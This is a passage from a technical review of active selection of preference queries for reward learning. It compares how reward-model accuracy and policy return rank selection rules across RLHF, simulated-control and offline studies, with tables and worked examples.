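Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier made a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reporting that moderately accurate reward models gave better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Each reward model judged relevance, factuality or completeness and had been trained for between 2 and 5,730 steps. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality and from about 45% to 70% for the other two. In all three tasks and at all three sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

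Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but differences in reward variance could explain their measurements about as well. The reward model used to train the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, and less variable rewards on factuality.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. Three other reward models scored the policies, and their accuracies (70%, 78% and 71%) were hardly higher than that of the best reward model being tested. The results are surface plots with no correlation coefficients, and the conclusion depends on where the highest point lies. If most of the reward models had moderate accuracy, the highest point would often fall among them by chance. A peak at moderate accuracy would also need to appear in repeated runs before anyone should rely on it.

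*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy and similar measures wrongly treat every departure from the true reward as harmful, because different errors affect policy training in different ways. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust, though this is no reason to prefer a less accurate model.

### What carries over to active selection

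The main correlations between accuracy and policy quality are:

| Study | How they obtained the policy | Reward models | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-1,280 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO on the reward model's labels | 9 | 0.77 |
| Razin and colleagues | Policy gradient, on-policy accuracy | 6 | −0.28 |

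A large gain in reward-model accuracy from active selection is decent evidence of better best-of-N results, at least on similar prompts. It is weaker evidence of better PPO results, because the reward model may already be accurate enough that further gains make little difference.

Most gains from active selection are small, however, and a correlation over a wide range of reward models is little guide to small differences. Suppose the correlation of 0.87 came from reward models whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. If the standard deviation were 1 point and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would be only about 0.17. The 17 reward models in the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues even included some trained on deliberately flipped preferences, which no selection rule would produce.

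The nine policies that people judged, which form 36 pairs, show the same problem. In 24 pairs, the two reward models differ in accuracy by more than 2 points, and the more accurate one produced the better policy 21 times. In the other 12, they differ by 2 points or less, and the more accurate one produced the better policy 6 times, no better than chance. These counts are only a rough guide because the pairs overlap and the votes are noisy, but many comparisons between selection rules involve differences of 2 points or less.

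Wen and colleagues ran a test that closely resembles a learning curve for random sampling. They split their training data into ten parts and trained one reward model on the first part, another on the first two, and so on. Under best-of-N, accuracy predicted policy quality much less well for these models than for models of different sizes trained on the same data. They think the reward models may have been too similar to each other. Reward models trained using two selection rules with the same label budget could easily be even more similar.

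A separate problem is which pairs the reward model gets wrong. An acquisition function that favours one kind of pair should make the reward model better on that kind and may make it worse on others, as training on on-policy pairs did for Razin and colleagues. A held-out set drawn from an old pool would have ranked their reward models in almost the opposite order to a held-out set of on-policy pairs. Correlations measured by flipping labels at random can't reveal this problem, because random flips don't favour any kind of pair.

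Experiments on active selection normally train every reward model from the same language model, so a mismatch in origin between the reward model and the policy can't favour one selection method over another. A mismatch in prompts still could, because a method that seeks out unusual prompts may move the reward model's training data away from the prompts used to train the policy.

Researchers who don't have the resources to train policies could still report on-policy accuracy and reward variance for each selection method. Measuring on-policy accuracy requires new labels, but calculating reward variance requires only the reward model's scores for a few responses per prompt from the starting policy.

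## Simulated control experiments that measure the policy

In simulated control, researchers can measure a policy's return directly, without a proxy judge, because they wrote the true reward. They hide it from the learner, which receives only labels. To produce a label, a script adds up the true reward in each of two short clips of behaviour and marks the clip with the higher total as preferred. Because the labels are scripted, researchers can repeat an experiment with many seeds and budgets. They can also test the reward model against the hidden reward, so one experiment could report both reward-model accuracy and policy return for every selection rule.

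The true reward in these experiments is a function somebody wrote, and it may not match what people prefer. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) used 100 comparisons to train a simulated cheetah to run. The scripted labels depended only on forward speed, so they ranked a clip of the cheetah sliding forward while lying down above one of it standing still. The cheetah trained on these labels moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over. With labels from people, it moved more naturally.

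These scripts also make no mistakes, so one label is enough to rank even a nearly tied pair correctly. An acquisition function that favours near-ties will therefore look less wasteful in such a simulation than it would with human labellers.

### Disagreement queries and random ones

Studies in simulated control usually use ensemble disagreement as the acquisition function, following *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses that paper's version, which scores a pair of clips as p(1 − p), where p is the share of the ensemble that prefers the first clip. With seven models, a four-to-three split scores 0.245 and a unanimous vote scores zero.

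Selecting preference queries by ensemble disagreement has not clearly beaten random selection. Hu and colleagues cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who studied Atari games, and Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) as finding that carefully designed selection rules often do only marginally better than random selection, and sometimes about the same. Gleave and Irving blamed a similar failure in language models on ensembles whose disagreement barely correlated with their errors. Hu and colleagues instead propose that selecting by disagreement may improve the reward model mostly on behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

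### Clips of behaviour the policy has left behind

Hu and colleagues build their experiments on PEBBLE, the method from the 2021 paper. PEBBLE keeps the agent's past experience in a buffer, trains the policy on it repeatedly, and also draws clips for labelling from past experience. After a simulated robot has learned to stand, some labels may therefore still be used to compare old clips of it falling over. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

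In one illustration, a point has to move across a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10). Each coordinate can change by at most 1 per step, so the fastest route takes nine steps. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. The learner gets only eight labels, each on a pair of five-step clips. Three versions of PEBBLE all choose the first pair at random. After that, one selects pairs at random from the whole buffer, another selects by disagreement, and the third uses only recent clips. The first two mostly picked clips from places the current policy rarely visited, and the third learned to reach the goal much faster.

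The reward learned from recent clips penalised detours more strictly than the true reward did. Hu and colleagues think this made it a better guide for the policy than the true reward, which changes only gradually from step to step. Razin and colleagues made a related point about language models, which can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model. On some four-legged walking tasks, Hu and colleagues' full method learned faster than the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

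The policy-aligned method selects recent clips by shrinking the buffer used for labelling. PEBBLE's buffer holds 100 trajectories, while the policy-aligned buffer usually holds the latest 10. The method draws pairs from this buffer at random, so it needs no acquisition function and only one reward model instead of an ensemble.

Performance fell when Hu and colleagues widened the pool again by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer. They had considered that a wider search might find high-reward behaviour for people to endorse, but it could do so only by chance. If the buffer is very small, however, the two clips in a pair may be too similar for a label to be very informative.

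### A bound on the current policy's value

Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound:

average error in estimated value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The training algorithm also estimates how much learned reward will follow each action, and α is the average error of those estimates.

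The first term is the reward error accumulated over time. The values under the true and learned rewards differ by the error in the immediate reward, plus γ times the difference in value at the next step. Applying this repeatedly gives ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which sums to ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in value. The sum assumes that the states a policy visits have the same distribution one step later, which is reasonable for steady walking but not for a single trip to a goal.

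A small bound means that the algorithm estimates the current policy's performance well, but it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm can find a better policy. Suppose a robot always takes the left of two corridors. A reward model that is exact on the left and badly wrong on the right has an ε of zero, even if the right corridor is much better. The general regret bound for a fully optimised policy accounts for this problem by also including the error on the best policy.

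In practice the robot tries new actions, because PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour. Once the robot has tried the right-hand corridor, clips of that attempt enter the recent buffer and can be labelled. This seems to be one reason exploration matters, and performance got worse when Hu and colleagues removed the reward for variety.

### How much of the gain comes from the queries

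In the cleanest test, Hu and colleagues added policy-aligned queries to PEBBLE and changed nothing else. They used three tasks, Walker_walk, Walker_run and Cheetah_run, with 100 labels each. Compared with the original, the modified version queried clips that the current policy was much more likely to produce, and its returns were considerably higher on all three tasks.

Hu and colleagues' most striking figures come from a fuller method that combines policy-aligned queries with two other changes. It draws half of the experience used to update the value estimates from the recent buffer, and it takes 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair as extra training data. On Walker_walk with 100 labels, this method earned an average return of 802.65, compared with 388.58 for PEBBLE. Training on the true reward earned 949.21, so the normalised returns are 0.85 for the fuller method and 0.41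 for PEBBLE. When the changes were added one at a time, policy-aligned queries helped, but the full gain also needed the change to the value updates, so the 414-point difference overstates the effect of better queries alone.

The full method's advantage was much less certain on tasks with a robot arm. That method unlocked a door in 80.2% of attempts, compared with 74.0% for PEBBLE, but both figures have standard deviations of about 38 points. If that is the spread between the five training runs, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 24 points.

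Hu and colleagues report returns, success rates and the likelihood of the queried clips, but not the accuracy of any reward model. Their results show that queries about recent behaviour can produce better policies. To establish that the two measures favour different rules, they would also need to show that disagreement queries had produced a more accurate reward model. The explanation also doesn't cover methods that collect fresh behaviour for every update, such as the one Christiano and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that those methods query recent behaviour anyway.

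### Asking what separates two good policies

Recent behaviour is only a rough guide to what a policy needs to learn, because even a clip from a recent policy can be useless if every sensible policy would behave the same way in that situation. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) select queries whose answers would change the choice between policies.

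In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It has time for only four moves, and walls block some of the paths. Two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. The robot can choose correctly after asking about only the apple and the corn, while a method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

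The algorithm, IDRL, starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It samples several of them and trains a policy for each as a candidate for the optimal policy. It then finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain and selects the query expected to reveal the most about that difference. It updates the distribution with the answer and repeats the process, periodically generating new candidates. At the end, it trains a policy on the average of the remaining reward functions.

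Lindner and colleagues considered trying to identify the optimal policy directly. But tracking a distribution over all possible policies is impractical, and identifying the best one hardly matters if the top few earn nearly the same return. Working with differences in return avoids using many labels to separate policies that are nearly tied.

If beliefs about the rewards follow a normal distribution, the uncertainty has an exact formula:

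variance of the difference in return = vᵀ Σ v

The vector v records how much more often the first policy visits each state than the second, and the matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances of the reward estimates. In the food example, v is 0 for the cherry and the pear, 1 for the apple and −1 for the corn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimates are independent, with a variance of 4 each for the cherry and the pear and 1 each for the apple and the corn. The difference in return then has a variance of 2. Rating the cherry exactly removes the most uncertainty about the reward function but leaves this variance at 2. Rating the apple exactly cuts it to 1, and then rating the corn cuts it to zero. A rule that only reduces uncertainty about rewards would start with the cherry and the pear, which don't affect the choice.

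### A better policy without a better reward estimate

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on two simulated robots, called Swimmer and Ant, that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The queries asked for numerical ratings of clips instead of comparisons. After 20 queries, the policies had the following regret, with stated uncertainties of at most 1:

| Selection rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
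| Random sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Expected improvement, an optimisation rule that selects clips likely to earn more reward than the best one so far, did slightly worse than random sampling, as did information gain. Both queried clips from the entire corridor, including parts the robot could not yet reach by itself. IDRL's queries began near the starting position and moved forward as the policy improved.

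In the same experiment, Lindner and colleagues measured the reward estimate by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the learned reward weights point in the same direction as the true ones. IDRL found much better policies on the Swimmer task without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. They don't claim that its estimate was worse than the others. But the result is direct evidence that policy quality can improve greatly without any change in an overall measure of the reward model. Reporting only cosine similarity would have hidden most of IDRL's benefit.

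On a simulated driving task, where the true reward was a weighted sum, IDRL beat plain information gain only slightly. A version for neural networks was tested on eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each. It learned faster on average and was clearly better on Hopper, but it did worse than random sampling on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah.

The pool of clips again accounts for part of the difference. IDRL drew clips from its candidate policies as well as from the current policy, which the other methods could not do. Without these extra clips it usually did worse, but it did better on Swimmer. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation between tasks comes from which clips are available.

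The extra policies also take a lot of computing time. The full corridor experiments took about 40 hours with IDRL and two to three hours with the simpler rules. The extra computation is worthwhile if each label requires an expert's time, but not if labels are easy to get.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

A related rule comes from *Active Preference Learning Using Maximum Regret* by Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020). It looks for two plausible reward functions whose favourite behaviours score badly under each other's standards, then asks the person to compare those behaviours. As Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, present it, the score for reward functions A and B is

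P(A) × P(B) × [R_A(a) − R_A(b) + R_B(b) − R_B(a)]

P is the current probability of each reward function, R_A and R_B are the total rewards that functions A and B assign, and a and b are the best trajectories under A and B.

In another invented example, reward function A favors speed and B favors quiet. Under A, a fast route scores 10 and a quiet one 4. Under B, the quiet route scores 8 and the fast one 5. The expression in brackets is 6 + 3 = 9, so the two routes make a good query. A third reward function, C, might have very different weights from A but still rank the same fast route first. The bracket for A and C is then zero, so the rule never uses a label to distinguish them.

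Ellis and colleagues report that this rule finds the best trajectory faster than maximizing information gain about the parameters. But it requires computing the best trajectory for every candidate reward function, which is difficult in complex environments. It is also designed to find the best trajectory, while a developer may want a reward function that ranks many trajectories correctly or works in another environment.

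Their own method lets researchers define how to measure agreement between two reward functions. It then chooses the query whose answer should leave the remaining plausible reward functions in closest agreement. Under one definition, two reward functions agree if they predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. Another uses EPIC, a distance designed to ignore differences that cannot affect which policy is optimal. A third compares how strongly the reward functions favour each of a set of trajectories.

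Ellis and colleagues' rule can distinguish between queries that have the same information gain. Suppose four reward functions are equally likely, and that 1 and 2 lead to one behaviour while 3 and 4 lead to another. One query would separate 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, and a second would separate 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. Either answer to either query rules out half of the reward functions, so both queries have an information gain of 0.69. After the first query, two reward functions drawn at random from those remaining still imply different behaviour half of the time. After the second, they always imply the same behaviour, so Ellis and colleagues' rule would choose the second query.

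Developers can define agreement using comparisons or trajectories from the setting where they will use the reward. For example, a person might label clips from a simulator while the rule measures agreement on trajectories of a real robot. EPIG also uses a target distribution, but it measures only uncertainty about labels.

Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to a new domain. They measured success by log-likelihood, EPIC distance and agreement about rankings, the same three quantities that their acquisition functions target. They avoided judging reward functions by the return of a trained policy, because a low return may result from the training algorithm. Their results therefore support choosing queries for the behaviour that a reward implies, but don't show how much a trained policy's return would improve.

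### Three measures of the same preferences

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses a language model to turn a person's instructions into weights on concepts such as safety or speed, then adjusts the weights using comparisons. Its experiments measure the learned weights, the accuracy of predicted preferences and the cost of the resulting policy. In the test that used all three measures, Mahmud and colleagues chose the comparisons at random to isolate the effect of language, so the test is evidence about the measures rather than about active selection.

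The table gives the results for a simulated household robot after five rounds of feedback. B-REX learns from comparisons alone, and the other rows use MAPLE with different language models. Policy cost is the policy's extra cost, under the true preferences, compared with a policy planned using those preferences.

| Method | Accuracy | Extra policy cost |
|---|---|---|
| B-REX | 82% | 1.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 0.67 |
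| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 3.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 0.55 |

In 10 of the 14 pairs of methods that differ in accuracy, the more accurate method also has the lower policy cost. Mistral-7B, for instance, does better than B-REX on both measures. But GPT-4o-mini is slightly more accurate than B-REX, and the cost of its policies is almost three times as high. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to badly wrong weights for certain instructions. A few such failures can raise the average cost a lot while lowering average accuracy by only a few points.

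On a car route-planning task, accuracy also improved without a matching improvement in weight distance. As B-REX received more comparisons, its accuracy approached MAPLE's, but its weights still pointed in a noticeably wrong direction. MAPLE's weights were already well aligned after the instructions, and further comparisons improved its accuracy without improving their alignment. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that B-REX was overfitting and might fail on unfamiliar trajectories.

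A separate experiment used active selection but measured only the reward model's accuracy. The simulated person could answer about 64% of all possible route comparisons, but only 43% of those picked for uncertainty. Thirty questions would therefore yield about 19 labels with random sampling and 13 with active selection, a difference that comparisons at equal label budgets leave out. When a language model screened out questions that looked too hard, the simulated person could answer 58% of the selected questions.

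### Accuracy and return on recorded data

Shin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they tested several selection rules by both held-out accuracy and return. They worked offline, so the agent couldn't try anything new, and the pool consisted of clips from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Their method learns a reward from the labelled pairs, assigns rewards to all the recorded steps, and trains a policy on them.

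Shin and colleagues first had to find tasks where the reward matters. On recordings of an expert HalfCheetah, training with the true reward gave a return of 468, while training with the same reward at every step gave 511. The policy algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher reward than expected. If all rewards are zero, every action gets the same weight and the policy imitates the data, which is enough when the data come from an expert. A high return on such a task is not evidence of a good reward model, so they concentrated on tasks where uninformative rewards clearly lowered the return.

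The comparison below covers five selection rules on two mazes and a traffic task called Flow Merge. These are the tasks for which accuracy and return are available after the same number of rounds. Dropout gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it, which takes less computation than an ensemble. Returns are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100.

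| Selection rule | Small maze: accuracy | Return | Medium maze: accuracy | Return | Flow Merge: accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 81.8% | 78.2 | 68.6% | 71.6 | 84.1% | 110.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 81.7% | 93.5 | 78.3% | 86.4 | 88.1% | 89.0 |
| Ensemble information gain | 77.0% | 89.2 | 82.4% | 71.0 | 86.1% | 92.1 |
| Dropout disagreement | 87.4% | 88.0 | 79.5% | 52.6 | 88.4% | 86.2 |
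| Dropout information gain | 71.5% | 61.3 | 75.6% | 44.4 | 89.3% | 84.2 |

Reward-model accuracy and policy return agree in some cases. In the medium maze, ensemble disagreement beat random sampling by about 10 points of accuracy and 15 points of return. In the small maze, dropout disagreement did better than random sampling on both measures, and dropout information gain did worse on both.

The two measures disagree in the other nine of the 12 comparisons between an active rule and random sampling, although two of those nine involve near-ties. On Flow Merge, all four active rules gave more accurate reward models but worse policies than random sampling. The order by return is the exact reverse of the order by accuracy. In the small maze, ensemble information gain gave a less accurate reward model than random sampling but a better policy.

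These reversals rest on three seeds per method, so some of them may be chance. The scaling also makes the differences on Flow Merge look larger than they are. A random policy earns 117.0 and the true reward leads to 160.3, so the 26 scaled points between the best and worst rules are only about 11 points of actual return. Shin and colleagues say that all the rules perform close to the true reward on this task. They also say that ensemble disagreement beats random sampling on all five main tasks, but the Flow Merge result contradicts this.

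The clearest win also depends on how the runs are averaged. In the medium maze, ensemble disagreement's lead over random sampling falls from 15 points to less than 1 when the average gives less weight to the highest and lowest runs. Most of the lead probably came from one bad run with random sampling.

Changing the policy algorithm can reverse the result. Ensemble disagreement beat random sampling in both mazes with AWR but lost in both with conservative Q-learning, another offline algorithm, scoring 54.8 to random sampling's 87.0 in the small maze and 33.1 to 41.1 in the medium one. Shin and colleagues suggest that selection rules and policy algorithms interact in complicated ways. The return of one trained policy therefore depends on both how useful the labels are in general and how well they suit that algorithm.

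In a small study with people, Shin and colleagues had six participants each label 100 random pairs from the medium maze, and the selection rules then chose from these. With 15 labels per person, random sampling averaged a return of 119.75 and ensemble disagreement averaged 117.25. When everyone's labels were combined into one larger pool, the two rules performed almost equally. Shin and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small pools, which gave active selection fewer informative pairs to choose from.

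### When broad accuracy is worth paying for

A reward model learned for one policy in one environment may be nearly useless in another. The food-collecting robot's reward model covers apples and corn but not cherries and pears, so it can't help if someone moves a wall and the robot has to choose between the cherry and the pear. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL, which they designed for a single environment, may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises.

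This wouldn't matter much if the robot could ask again. It could ask about the apple and the corn now, and about the other two foods only if someone moves the wall. That would take four queries in total, the same as asking about everything at the start, and the robot would save two if the wall never moved. The case for broad accuracy is much stronger when the labels have to be collected in advance. For example, a company may have an expert for only one month, or may plan to release a reward model to people who will train their own policies.

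Hu and colleagues' experiments show a milder version of the problem. On the four-legged walking tasks, their method improved quickly while labels were coming in and levelled off after they stopped. One likely reason is that the policy's behaviour kept changing, but the reward model received no labels on the new behaviour. Some labels on less familiar behaviour might have helped at that stage, even though they slowed learning earlier.

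A reward model can be broadly accurate without being equally accurate everywhere. Lindner and colleagues suggest choosing queries that lead to good policies across a range of environments, and Ellis and colleagues' method already accepts examples from the intended setting. Both approaches require developers to know roughly where they will use the reward. If they don't, learning about cherries and pears as well is a reasonable precaution.

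Rare but serious mistakes are another reason to look beyond current behaviour. As an example of a wasted query, Hu and colleagues describe asking a robot's overseer about behaviour that could harm people while the robot is struggling to pick up blocks. The answer won't improve the robot's grip. But if the robot may later work near people, it would be unwise to wait for dangerous behaviour to appear in the recent buffer before asking about it.

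## Language-model experiments that score the data or the policy in more than one way

In language-model experiments, which selection rule scores best can depend on the proxy judge and on whether the study scores the reward model or the policy. Two studies from 2026 report enough measures to check this. Melikidze and colleagues score both a reward model and a policy for every selection rule, and Oh and colleagues score each policy by its win rate and its accuracy on standard benchmarks.

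### Nine ways to pick two responses out of 30

In Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline, thirty open-weight language models each answer about 60,000 prompts. The models range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the pool contains very good and very bad answers. The selection rule then picks one pair of responses per prompt to compare.

Another language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is the proxy judge. It rates each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. Each rating is an average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gives each digit, so 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives a rating of 4.4. In a test on existing preference pairs, this removed all ties, while whole-number ratings tied on 14.7% of pairs. Letting the judge reason before rating made it agree less often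 with the existing preferences, because it then usually put all its probability on one digit.

The study compares nine rules:

| Rule | Pair it selects |
|---|---|
| Random | Two responses at random |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses, and one of the other three |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, after the judge has rated every one |
| DeltaQwen | Always the answers of Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B, with the larger model's marked as preferred |
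| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference probability |
| DTS | Two responses that could each plausibly be the best |
| MaxMinLCB | A response that looks reliably strong, and its toughest rival |
| DRTS | One response that could plausibly be the best, and one that could plausibly be the worst |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest gap under optimistic assumptions |

Only the last five are active selection methods. They estimate each response's reward and the uncertainty around it with an ensemble of 20 small networks, which the pipeline updates after every 64 prompts. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB themselves.

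Suppose the ensemble estimates the rewards of three responses as 2.0 ± 0.2 for A, 1.0 ± 1.0 for B and −1.0 ± 0.3 for C (invented figures). The chance that people prefer A to B could be from 45% to 90%, and the chance that they prefer A to C from 92% to 97%. InfoMax picks A and B because the range for that pair is the widest. DeltaUCB picks A and C because A's reward could be up to 3.5 higher than C's but only up to 2.2 higher than B's. A reward model would probably learn more about people's preferences from the label on A and B, because the label on A and C is nearly certain in advance. But the label on A and C gives a policy a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one.

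### Which rule wins depends on the test

The training data from each rule was used to train a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows their gains over that starting model, which scored 0.506 on the policy benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The table also shows the average gap between the judge's ratings of the preferred and rejected responses.

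| Rule | Policy benchmarks | RewardBench 2 | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 2.8 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 2.6 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.318 | 3.3 |
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.036 | +0.287 | 0.9 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.224 | 0.3 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 0.5 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 0.2 |

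The study treats differences smaller than 0.008 on the policy benchmarks or 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as ties. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random sampling on both measures, while DTS and MaxMinLCB do worse than it on both. InfoMax ties with random sampling on RewardBench 2, where it is 0.019 ahead, but is 0.030 behind on the policy benchmarks.

DeltaQwen gives the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Because it is a fixed rule, this result is evidence about the two measures, not about active selection. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to DeltaQwen's lack of diversity. When every training pair comes from the same two models, a reward model can get the labels right by recognising the larger model's style, which helps little on a benchmark full of other models' answers.

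Across the nine rules, the rank correlation between policy gains and reward-model gains is only 0.18. It rises to 0.68 without DeltaQwen, so this one unusual rule accounts for much of the disagreement.

An active rule also produces a full reversal when the prompts change. The study repeated the comparison on prompts from the Skywork dataset, from Skywork and UltraFeedback combined, and from the Tulu 3 project.

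| Prompts | InfoMax minus random, policy | InfoMax minus random, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | −0.030 | +0.019 |
| Skywork | −0.021 | +0.021 |
| Combined | −0.026 | +0.031 |
| Tulu 3 | −0.032 | −0.054 |

With the Skywork and combined prompts, InfoMax gives a significantly better reward model than random sampling and a significantly worse policy. The reward model's lead is barely significant with the Skywork prompts, and the combined set contains those prompts, so the two leads aren't independent. The policy result is more reliable, since InfoMax gives a worse policy with all four sets of prompts.

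InfoMax produces poor policies, probably because it most often selects answers from small, older models. The quality of those answers was erratic, whereas the largest models nearly always earned high ratings, which left the ensemble with little uncertainty about them. InfoMax's preferred responses had an average rating of 3.67, below the 4.04 average for all the responses picked by random sampling, preferred or not. A policy trained on such pairs mostly learns which of two mediocre answers is better. The same pairs can still help a reward model, which has to rank bad answers too.

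### The reward-model win is less secure

When Melikidze and colleagues reran DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, both rules kept their advantage over random sampling in policy quality but not in reward-model accuracy. The average policy gains were +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, more than double the +0.046 from random sampling. On RewardBench 2, the averages were +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as random sampling's +0.278 from a single run.

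How the settings were chosen may explain part of the drop. Each active rule had a grid of 12 settings, and the study picked the best ones by their scores on the same benchmarks that it reports. Random sampling has no settings to tune. If all 12 settings were equally good and the study tried each once, the best score would still be expected to be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average by luck. The standard deviation between seeds on RewardBench 2 was 0.025 for DRTS and 0.011 for DeltaUCB, so luck could add about 0.04 for DRTS and 0.02 for DeltaUCB. That is enough to explain the whole drop for DRTS but only about a third of the drop for DeltaUCB.

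The study also chose the settings separately for the two measures, so DeltaUCB's two scores come from different settings and probably from different sets of comparisons. A developer who wanted one dataset for both purposes might not get both gains in the table. InfoMax is the only active rule with the same settings for both measures, which makes its reversal easier to trust.

### Contrast between responses

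Across the nine rules, policy gains correlated much more strongly with the rating gap than with reward-model gains on RewardBench 2 (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.18). DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, and the ones they preferred have average ratings of about 4.86. But the rejected responses are nearly as good, so the policy has little to learn from the difference.

This supports the delta learning hypothesis behind DeltaQwen, that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than how good the responses are. The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, since MaxMin has the widest gap but ranks fourth. Nine rules are also a small sample, and four of them were designed to produce wide gaps.

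Zhao and Jun's argument for querying near-ties looks weak for DPO training. A policy trained with DPO needs pairs that clearly steer it towards better answers, and those pairs are often easy to label.

The policy average combines benchmarks that rank the methods differently. It includes tests of maths, instruction following and truthfulness, as well as AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of general answer quality. Gains on AlpacaEval 2 are often several times as large as the others, so they dominate the average. DeltaQwen's policy has the highest average gain when AlpacaEval 2 is included, but without it DeltaQwen averages 0.077 and DRTS 0.083.

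### Label savings and the training algorithm

The learning curves show much larger label savings for policy quality than for reward-model accuracy. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better policy than 60,000 comparisons chosen at random, a saving of 83% to 92%. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full original UltraFeedback dataset, a saving of about a third.

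The larger figure depends on DPO, because random sampling did poorly with it. Melikidze and colleagues also trained policies with two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO. IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO adjusts for response length when it compares the preferred and rejected responses. The gains on the policy benchmarks were:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
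| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

DRTS leads random sampling by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO lead is no larger than the standard deviation between seeds that the study measured for that algorithm. DeltaQwen does best with DPO but falls below random sampling with IPO and SimPO. InfoMax's policy breaks down under IPO, and its maths score falls from 0.758 to about zero.

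Switching from DPO to SimPO requires no extra labels and improves on random sampling with DPO more than active selection does. Random sampling with SimPO scores +0.166, compared with +0.127 for DRTS with DPO. This advantage also comes from AlpacaEval 2, because on the other three benchmarks DRTS with DPO has the larger average gain (0.083, compared with 0.057 for random sampling with SimPO).

DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached their best scores with far fewer comparisons than random sampling under all three algorithms. A team that can collect only 10,000 labels would therefore gain more from these methods than the final scores suggest. But it would also have to generate responses from 30 models for every prompt, which took about 600 GPU hours in this study, compared with 32 for the selection.

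### Random sampling from the policy's own responses

Oh and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about active selection. In their experiments, the policy generates both responses in each pair and receives a DPO update after each round of labels.

The experiments compared random sampling with one active rule from Muldrew and colleagues. The rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable. It then picks the pairs of responses to those prompts with the widest gap in implied reward, which DPO derives from how much training has changed the policy's probability of producing each response.

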